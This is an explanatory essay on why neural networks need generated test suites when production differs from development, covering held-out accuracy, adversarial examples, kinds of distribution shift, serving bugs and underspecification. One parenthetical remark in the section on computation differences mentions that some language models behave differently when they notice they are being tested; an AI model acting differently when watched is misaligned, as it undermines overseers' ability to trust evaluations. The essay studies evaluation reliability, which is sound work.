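# Why neural networks need testing when production differs from development, and how testing complements verification

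## How trained networks are checked

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behavior from examples instead of written instructions. Engineers use neural networks to steer cars, detect malicious software and help aircraft avoid collisions. They train and check a network in a development environment, using particular data, software and hardware. The network then runs in a production environment, where the inputs, users and surroundings can be different. Engineers have two main ways to find out beforehand whether it will go wrong there. In testing, they run the network on chosen inputs and look for wrong behavior. In verification, they prove mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

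### A function that nobody wrote

Mathematically, a network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers (say, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (a score for each kind of object the photograph might show). It consists of many units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged.

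The engineer chooses the number of layers and neurons, and training sets the weights. A training program measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of labeled examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Developers therefore influence the network's rules only indirectly, through the data and the design, as *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out. As a result, a fault can originate in the training data even if every line of code is correct (Marijan and Gotlieb, *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, 2022).

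Code coverage, a standard tool of software testing, is no help with neural networks. It measures the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run, because a line that has never run may hide a bug. Suppose a program fails only when its input equals one particular number. The faulty line sits behind an "if", so random tests will almost never reach it, but the coverage figure will at least show that it hasn't run. A network has no such line, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, just with different numbers.

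Pei and colleagues measured how little code coverage says on fifteen networks, which classified handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps or chose steering angles for a car. Ten randomly picked inputs ran 100% of the code of every network, and for most of them a single input was enough. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons above the chosen threshold, and in the three photograph classifiers they activated 1.5% or less. So full code coverage is nearly free for a network and tells the tester almost nothing. (It doesn't follow that counting active neurons is a good replacement. That needs evidence of its own.)

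### What held-out accuracy estimates

Engineers usually check a network without looking inside it. They set aside part of their data before training and later count how many of those examples the network gets right. In practice, they often split the data into three sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, gives a separate use for each: training data for fitting the weights, validation data for choices such as the design or when to stop training, and a third set that stays untouched until all those choices are final. Data used to decide when to stop can't give an independent check afterwards, whatever they are called. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on the untouched set.

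What does that number say about examples nobody has collected yet? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the reasoning. Let $\ell$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error on $n$ held-out examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label, is

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and held-out accuracy is $1 - \hat R(f)$. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over everything that the same source of data could produce. Three conditions together make the first a fair estimate of the second:

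- the held-out data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them;
- the examples are independent draws from one and the same probability distribution;
- there are enough of them.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose a network's true accuracy is 90%. Its measured accuracy will typically be off by about three percentage points on a held-out set of 100 examples, and by about 0.3 points on a set of 10,000. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For instance, some reuse of held-out data may only widen the margin of error.

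The condition about a single distribution matters most after release. Researchers usually state it for the training and held-out data together and call such data i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed". Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the condition matters because training picks up correlations and in general cannot separate a cause from a coincidence. If most of the sick patients in a set of medical scans went through one model of scanner, a network could score well by recognizing the scanner. Its held-out accuracy would remain a correct estimate as long as future scans came from the same mixture of machines and patients. In a hospital with different equipment, recognizing the scanner would no longer work, and nobody could have learned this from the held-out score. Sculley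 and colleagues call it a truism that moving models from research into production is difficult precisely because the i.i.d. assumption often doesn't hold there.

Training and test data can also match each other but differ from the data a network receives in production. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, observed that image collections tend toward clean, typical views, while people with phones take odd pictures. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag and gave the picture to a state-of-the-art vision model of the time, which returned only the tag "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. The example shows how a model could do well on held-out images from a tidy collection and badly on ordinary phone pictures, though one photograph is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

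### Specifications and adversarial examples

Held-out data define correct behavior one example at a time, while a specification states precisely which inputs are under consideration and what the output must satisfy for all of them. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behavior inconsistent with the specification.

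A program that sorts a list can be specified by saying that its output must contain the same items as its input, in order. Nobody can write a similar specification for a network that recognizes sloths, because it would have to define which arrays of pixels show a sloth. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues at Columbia University, who built several testing and verification tools, compared writing a full specification for a network to writing one for the human brain. They settled for partial properties, which state that a particular kind of change to the input should not change the answer.

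The property that researchers have studied most concerns small changes to pixels. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and let every pixel move by at most some amount $\epsilon$. The altered versions form the perturbation set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i\},$$

and the specification is that $f$ assigns the label $y$ to every $x'$ in that set. Other perturbation sets are possible, such as all rotations of an image by up to five degrees.

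Networks often violate this property. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph that a network classifies as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After they add a little calculated noise, a person would still call the image a sloth, but the network classifies it as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. No pixel changes by more than 0.0078, which is two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do.

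The altered sloth is an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has deliberately changed, often only slightly, to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change that raised the network's error the most, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

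*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such faint noise matters, using a single neuron. If the neuron has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases its weighted sum by $\epsilon m n$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with $\epsilon = 0.0078$ the sum grows by more than $1{,}000m$, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so an attacker has to calculate the shifts.

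The term has since come to be used more loosely. Goodfellow, who coined it, notes that no definition is generally accepted and argues that the change need not be small. He counts his bagged apple as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Small changes remain popular in research because nobody has to label the results, since a very slightly altered picture of a sloth still shows a sloth. Goodfellow calls this exercise a toy game that is useful for basic research but a poor model of real attacks, though nobody has fully solved it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists retraining on adversarial examples, certified techniques and formal verification as the most promising defenses, and notes that they reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

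### Two questions and four kinds of check

The word "testing" has caused some confusion. Marijan and Gotlieb observe that machine-learning researchers use it for estimating a model's accuracy, while software engineers use it for examining how a whole system behaves, including its reliability and its response to odd inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) offers definitions broad enough for both groups. It defines testing as evaluating the system in several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of situations. For neural networks, that argument is normally a proof about a specification.

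Engineers can decide which inputs to check separately from whether to use testing or verification. An engineer might care only about naturally occurring inputs, or might want assurance about arbitrary and degenerate ones. Either method can be used with either choice of inputs, which gives four combinations.

| | Ordinary inputs, from the same distribution as the development data | Unusual inputs, which someone has altered or sought out |
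|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Held-out accuracy | Attack-based tests: accuracy on adversarial examples |
| **Prove** | Statistical learning theory: a ceiling on the expected error | Robustness proofs: no input in a perturbation set changes the answer |

Most everyday practice falls in the top-left cell. The cell below it contains learning theory, which is sound mathematics that few engineers use. It provides a limit that a model's error on new data is unlikely to exceed, calculated from the error on the training data and a measure of how flexible that type of model is. Goodfellow and Papernot described these guarantees as often too conservative for practical use, and Sculley and colleagues judged in 2025 that the growth of models had made the problem worse. The guarantees also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so even a tighter one would not cover the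 hospital with the other scanner.

In an attack-based test, the tester alters held-out images to fool the network and measures accuracy again. The result depends heavily on the attack. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. A robustness proof avoids this problem because it covers every alteration in the perturbation set, including those that no known attack would find. But each proof applies only to alterations of one image, and someone has to choose both the image and the set.

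Unusual inputs can arise without an attacker, for example from fog or a dirty lens. Kohli and colleagues tested software agents that navigated mazes as well as humans on average. They searched for mazes in which the agents would fail to reach the goal, and found surprisingly simple ones. Nobody had tampered with the agents' inputs, and random sampling had almost never produced such a maze.

This matters because Goodfellow and Papernot considered testing on naturally occurring inputs sufficient for traditional applications, and reserved the need for verification on unusual inputs for security. The case for generated test suites disputes the part about traditional applications. If production differs from development, then the inputs that occur naturally in production may be unusual by the standard of the held-out data, with no attacker anywhere. The argument has five premises:

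1. Held-out accuracy estimates a network's performance on one distribution, the one that supplied the held-out data.
2. The production environment departs from that distribution, a difference known as distribution shift.
3. Some of the network's failures lie in that departure, among kinds of input that the held-out data contain rarely or never.
4. A program that generates inputs and searches among them can find such failures before release.
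5. A proof covers only the inputs and the property that its specification states, so failures outside the specification remain possible.

The conclusion is that developers need generated test suites as well as held-out accuracy, even when they have proofs. The premises about held-out accuracy and about proofs follow from the definitions. The other three are empirical, and any of them could be false in a given case. Production might hardly differ from development, the network might handle the difference, or the search might find only inputs that will never occur in use.

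## How production comes to differ from development

A network that scores well on held-out data can do worse in production because the inputs or their correct labels come from a different distribution, or because the software and hardware compute something different from what the developers checked. Held-out accuracy estimates performance under $P$, the distribution of inputs and correct labels in development, but users experience performance under $Q$, the corresponding distribution in production.

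### Kinds of distribution shift

Both $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Any such distribution factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label once the input is known. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, uses the standard names:

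- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays. A car drives into its first snow, but a pedestrian in the snow is still a pedestrian.
- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ stays. During an epidemic more patients have the disease, with the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: $p(y \mid x)$ changes. A bank redefines a suspicious payment, so an identical payment gets a new correct label.

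Some cases fit more than one definition. Suppose a network sorts tissue slides in a hospital where 1% of slides are malignant. The hospital then becomes a cancer referral center, and the share rises to 20%. Malignant tissue looks the same as it always did, so this is label shift. Now take a pattern that appears on 90% of malignant slides and 10% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a slide with the pattern is malignant used to be

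$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%,$$

and the same calculation with 20% in place of 1% gives 69%. So $p(y \mid x)$ has changed too, and the case also meets the definition of concept shift. If the pattern is all the network has to go on, "healthy" was its best answer before and "malignant" is its best answer now.

Label shift is still the more useful name here because it means that the proportions of malignant and benign slides changed but the appearance of each kind did not. The engineer can therefore keep the network and correct its output for the new share of malignant slides. If pathologists had instead redefined which growths count as malignant, someone would have to relabel the data.

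Differences between production and development can also be classified by what the training data lacked. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) takes two such categories, diversity shift and correlation shift, from an earlier benchmark. In diversity shift, production inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, while the process that generates the labels stays the same. In the paper's example, labels follow $y = \cos(x_1)\cos(x_2)$ everywhere, but the training data have a hole about as wide as one of the waves. A model has to predict the shape inside the hole without any examples from it. If the holes are much smaller than a wave, the surrounding examples reveal the shape, so an input can be new without being difficult. In correlation shift, a coincidence in the training data weakens or reverses. In the paper's example, the true rule is $y = \cos(x)$,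 but the training data include an extra feature $c$ that always equals $y$. A model can score perfectly by copying $c$, but it fails once $c$ no longer matches $y$.

Pathology images contain something much like the extra feature: a recognizable signature of the laboratory they came from, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* reports that one AI model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy only because it came from a hospital whose earlier samples had almost all been healthy.

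Features from a pathology model can reveal which medical center an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten foundation models for pathology, which are networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They passed 2,000 image patches from five medical centers through each model and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. With one model's features, the classifier identified the right center 99.3% of the time and the right cancer type 83% of the time. When the cancer type predicted with that model was wrong, the closest image of the wrongly predicted type came from the patient's own center in more than 95% of cases, against 20% by chance. These results give good reason to expect lower accuracy at a new hospital, although the experiment did not measure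 it.

### The same network with a different mix of inputs

A network's overall error can rise even if it gets no worse at anything. Suppose a vehicle's camera network errs on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. The development data are 95% daytime, but in production the vehicle drives by day only 60% of the time. The overall error is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

in development and

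$$0.60 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 9.2\%$$

in production. The network makes more than three times as many errors, although its weights, its daytime error and its night error are all unchanged.

The developers could have predicted this if they had recorded the time of day, reported the error separately for day and night, and known roughly how much night driving to expect. A held-out set of 1,000 images would contain about 50 night images, with about 10 errors among them. That gives a night error of 20%, give or take six percentage points, which is imprecise but high enough to be alarming. This method does not work for a condition that is missing from the data. If production includes fog but no held-out image shows it, there is no fog error to put into the formula.

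There is a limit on the damage that doesn't require knowing where the network fails. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

"The network gets this example wrong" is itself an event. Its probability is the expected error, which is $R_P(f)$ under $P$ and $R_Q(f)$ under $Q$. It follows at once that

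$$|R_P(f) - R_Q(f)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If there are finitely many cases, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the vehicle, that is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.95-0.60| + |0.05-0.40|) = 0.35$, assuming that daytime images look alike in both environments and so do night images. The bound therefore guarantees a production error of at most $2.9 + 35 = 37.9\%$, while the true error is 9.2%.

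The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the network is always right by day and always wrong at night. The error rate would rise by 35 percentage points only in that case. With error rates of 2% by day and 20% at night, moving 35% of the probability from day to night raises the overall error rate by $0.35 \times (20\% - 2\%) = 6.3$ percentage points.

With real images the bound is usually useless. Total variation counts every difference between two distributions, including those that don't matter for the task. If a classifier can tell which of two hospitals an image came from with accuracy $a$, on an even mix of both, the distance between the hospitals' image distributions is at least $2a - 1$. An accuracy of 99% gives 0.98, and a bound of 98 percentage points rules out almost nothing. The distance would be just as large for a network that ignored staining completely.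 It is also hard to estimate. Two sets of photographs rarely have an image in common, so comparing how often each image appears gives a distance of 1 even if both sets came from the same camera on the same day.

Other measures of shift have a similar weakness. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, using models that output a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. After July 2020, the share of sets containing the right label fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the size of the fall. Lee's models were boosted decision trees, not neural networks, but the detectors compare data without using the model, so there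 is little reason to expect them to rank the falls much better for neural networks.

Developers therefore need to run the network on inputs like those in production, but choosing these inputs is difficult because developers have only partial knowledge of $Q$.

### Losses that researchers have measured

Labeling production data is expensive, so researchers have developed methods to predict a network's accuracy from unlabeled inputs. Some use the network's own confidence, and others use the agreement between several networks. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 datasets, each of which differed in some way from its models' training data. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation between the models' rankings by predicted and actual accuracy exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on each of two collections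 of small pictures with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. No method was effective on either of two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, a group on which models tend to do badly, the average correlation was −0.25, meaning that models with higher predicted accuracy tended to be somewhat less accurate.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work for synthetic damage and generally fail for natural shifts, but some of their results don't fit this pattern. Only four methods passed on ImageNet-C, the best-known synthetic collection, while nine passed on photographs with naturally varied backgrounds. There were only four datasets, out of 29, on which more than half of the methods passed, and ranking models is easier than predicting an error rate.

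The loss of accuracy can be large, even for common objects. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models that answer questions about images could tell if a given common object was in a photograph of a street or an everyday scene. In the hard cases, two other networks had both found only a weak connection between the object and the picture, for example because the object was marginal to the scene or had an unusual form. GPT-4o answered 91.95% of ordinary questions correctly and 65.13% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The models often overlooked objects that were there. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, recognized 84% of them in ordinary cases and 41% in hard ones.

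Lin and colleagues chose the hard cases for their difficulty, so the 27 points don't measure what GPT-4o would lose by moving to a new city. Most of the models also date from 2024. In the vehicle example, their result corresponds roughly to the error at night, and the share of driving done at night is still unknown.

Changes in what users ask can also matter. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned 81 small language models on requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on requests from another. They compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on requests from the test setting. GPT-4o judged the oracle's answer to be better in 73% of comparisons on average, across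 192 settings. This percentage includes cases where the oracle's answer was only slightly better as well as cases where it was right and the other was wrong, so it shows that training data from the right setting helps but doesn't measure how many answers were bad.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of a Google mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, counting those that emerged during 39 months of follow-up, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it influence care. They found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, the score above which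 the system flags a case. If a new site's images raise all scores, for instance, an old threshold flags too many healthy women. The trial on live data was still needed after the large retrospective test, and because it didn't affect care, the researchers could correct the threshold before any patient depended on it.

The cause of the best-known recent failures in driving is less clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 driverless systems. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the system had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognized the construction zone, or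 both. The form's separate field for the cause is blank. Waymo's software update addressed both problems, so it doesn't show which was at fault in any given event. The report gives no information about whether the development data contained too few construction zones, so calling these failures distribution shift would be a guess. Even so, any tester of freeway driving would want to include the conditions in which they happened.

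### When the same weights compute something else

So far the network $f$ has been the same function in both environments. In production it may not be, even if nobody touches the weights. Engineers often run a finished network on different chips, with less precise numbers, and with a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip) that rearranges the calculation to save time. Call the function that users actually get $\tilde f$. The change in error then splits into two parts:

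$$R_Q(\tilde f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{R_Q(\tilde f) - R_Q(f)}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{distribution shift}}.$$

The total variation bound limits only the part due to distribution shift. The computation part can be large even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. (Proofs about a network have a similar gap if they assume exact arithmetic. And some language models behave differently when they notice that they are being tested, which is a separate difficulty again.)

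Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which production differed from development. The company serves its language model, Claude, on three families of chips. In August and early September 2025, users complained of worse answers, and engineers eventually traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the serving software.

One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 version to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of that version's requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

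Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The remaining fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities 0.4012 and 0.4008. In 32 bits their order is clear, but the 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, and both become roughly 0.4004. Different parts of the program can then rank the tokens differently, which sometimes caused the most probable token to be dropped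 from consideration.

Engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The behavior also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

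Anthropic tested its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and deployed changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token does not always spoil the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions, its score varies by about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. Even if 0.8% of the requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the drop would not stand out. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

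In response, Anthropic switched to an exact routine for finding the top tokens, added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An evaluation on a separate development server, however large, could not have caught the routing error, because the error was in how production assigned requests to servers.

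### Larger and more varied training sets

One could object that much of this is a problem of small datasets, and that if developers trained on everything, $P$ would be so broad that little in production would fall outside it.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) supports this view. It points out that ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially damaged pictures mentioned above, no longer tests what it used to. Image sets gathered from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model that learns from them has been trained on similar damage. This helps the model's users, because blur has become less of a problem, but a high score on ImageNet-C can't show whether a model copes with things it was never trained on.

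Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models on them. Average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied far more between models. They also showed the images to 19 people for two and a half seconds each, and the best models matched or beat the best person, so the best models do generalize to some truly new inputs. But the distortions are deliberately artificial, and Li and colleagues tuned the hardest level until either people or a standard model could only guess, so the results are little evidence of how models will handle fog or images from a new hospital.

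Studies of natural shifts are less encouraging. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight foundation models for satellite imagery on 11 tasks, each with a change such as a new region, period or sensor. The models did about 20% worse after the change, regardless of their size, design or training method. They were about as robust as general-purpose vision models, and even as models with only ordinary supervised training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested similar models on damaged satellite images, also found that specialized pretraining did not improve accuracy. In one of its test setups, the specialized models were also more overconfident than the general ones at every type and severity of damage.

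In pathology, models trained on more data do seem to be more robust. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues compared 20 foundation models on images from many hospitals, in a study that the Berlin research institute BIFOLD announced in June 2026. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), citing an earlier version of the study, gives robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. No model was fully robust, and correcting for the hospitals' staining and signatures did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

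The objection is thus partly right. More varied training data can make once-unfamiliar inputs familiar to a model, and a developer who can collect night images should do so. This works best against kinds of covariate shift that someone has already photographed. It doesn't help when the correct answer changes after training or when a request is misrouted. Broader training data also makes robustness harder to judge. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when users' goals or ways of interacting with it change. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they often can't tell whether a good score reflects generalization or training on similar examples.

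## Failures that a good test score conceals

### Blind spots and other errors

A network can classify 99% of its held-out examples correctly and still fail on nearly every input of one particular kind, if that kind makes up less than 1% of the examples. A blind spot is a kind of input that the network systematically gets wrong and that rarely or never appears in its held-out data. Suppose a road-sign classifier misreads every sign with snow on its lower half, and one development image in 5,000 shows such a sign. A held-out set of 10,000 images will include about two of them, which lower the network's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. There is a 14% chance that the set includes none. In a town where 5% of signs have snow on their lower half in January, these errors lower the network's accuracy by five percentage points.

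Many errors in a held-out set are scattered rather than concentrated in one kind of input. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on the same pictures. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One test picture was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both pictures right. The actual share was 21.83%. Almost all pairs of test pictures behaved like this, so knowing that a network got one picture wrong barely helped predict which others it would get wrong.

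Errors in a blind spot are correlated, so a network that misreads one snowy sign will probably misread the next. But Jordan's comparison can't rule out a blind spot that all 60,000 networks share. If every network gets a picture wrong, the result doesn't vary between runs, so it looks independent of the results on other pictures.

Someone has to construct an adversarial example, whereas the inputs in a blind spot can occur naturally. The two can overlap, since an attacker may find and exploit a blind spot.

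An input can also lie outside the task. If snow hides the whole sign, no answer is correct, so the classifier's output doesn't reveal a blind spot. A valid input is one that a human expert would recognize as belonging to the task and could label with confidence. The half-covered sign is valid because drivers can still read it.

### Equal scores from different networks

Two networks with the same held-out accuracy may behave quite differently once the data change, so treating them as interchangeable, as developers often do, can be a mistake. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

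They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ or $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and both fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, however, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. The forecast depends on something arbitrary, such as the fitting program's initial guess. A large network has the same problem on a bigger scale, because many different settings of its weights fit the data about equally well.

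Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that biases every model the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the image doesn't show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use it, and retraining on the same data won't help. In an underspecified procedure, a model that would work in production can score just as well as one that wouldn't, and the developer gets one or the other by luck.

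To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly with small changes such as a new random seed, confirmed that held-out accuracy stayed the same, and then ran stress tests. A stress test checks a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular property, such as its accuracy on one group of patients or with an unfamiliar camera.

One case study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. It also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, at its highest level of damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

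| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

A standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures means that the best and worst of 50 copies will typically be about 11 points apart, compared with about half a point on undamaged pictures. A copy's rank on the undamaged pictures also gave little indication of its rank on the damaged ones.

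Still, the differences between copies are small compared with the average loss. The typical ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated pictures, and a developer who trained 50 copies and kept the best would recover only about a tenth of that. Most of the loss is common to all the copies. (Changing the seed probably understates the problem, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, because it explores only some of the models that fit the data equally well.)

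Another case study used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions with different random starting weights in the last stage of training and tested them on a type of camera that the training data didn't include. The versions' scores for ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the versions also produced probabilities that were equally trustworthy on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the new one. A clinic with that camera could therefore get different referrals depending on which version it received.

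These networks are old, but later work supports the main finding and adds an important qualification. Jordan asked whether a lucky seed produces a better network or just a better score, and found that on ordinary data it is almost entirely the score. When Jordan split the test pictures into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Under distribution shift, the differences between networks were real. Across 1,000 copies of a smaller classifier, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same objects. Even on the sketches, the best and worst of 50 copies would be only a little over one point apart.

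Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated what variation between seeds would mean for claims that one medical-imaging model beats another. Normally the uncertainty about the difference between two models shrinks as the test set grows. They add a term for each model's seed, so that the standard error becomes

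$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the difference on a single image, $n$ is the number of test images, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds. If both are one percentage point, the standard error never falls below 1.4 points. A model that leads by one point then has roughly a 24% chance of being the worse one, even with an unlimited test set.

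I suspect that one point is too high for ordinary held-out data.

 

Sanchez and colleagues took the figure from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and they acknowledge that the variation may be smaller on larger sets. Jordan's analysis gives a reason to expect this. For a two-class problem with error rate $e$ and $n$ test examples, noise from the limited test set produces a standard deviation between seeds of about $\sqrt{e/2n}$. With 10% errors and 100 examples, that is 2.2 percentage points, even if the networks do not really differ. The comparison is rough because the medical studies used measures other than accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues also warn that differences within subgroups of patients may remain substantial when the overall variation is small.

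### How many clean tests a rare failure takes

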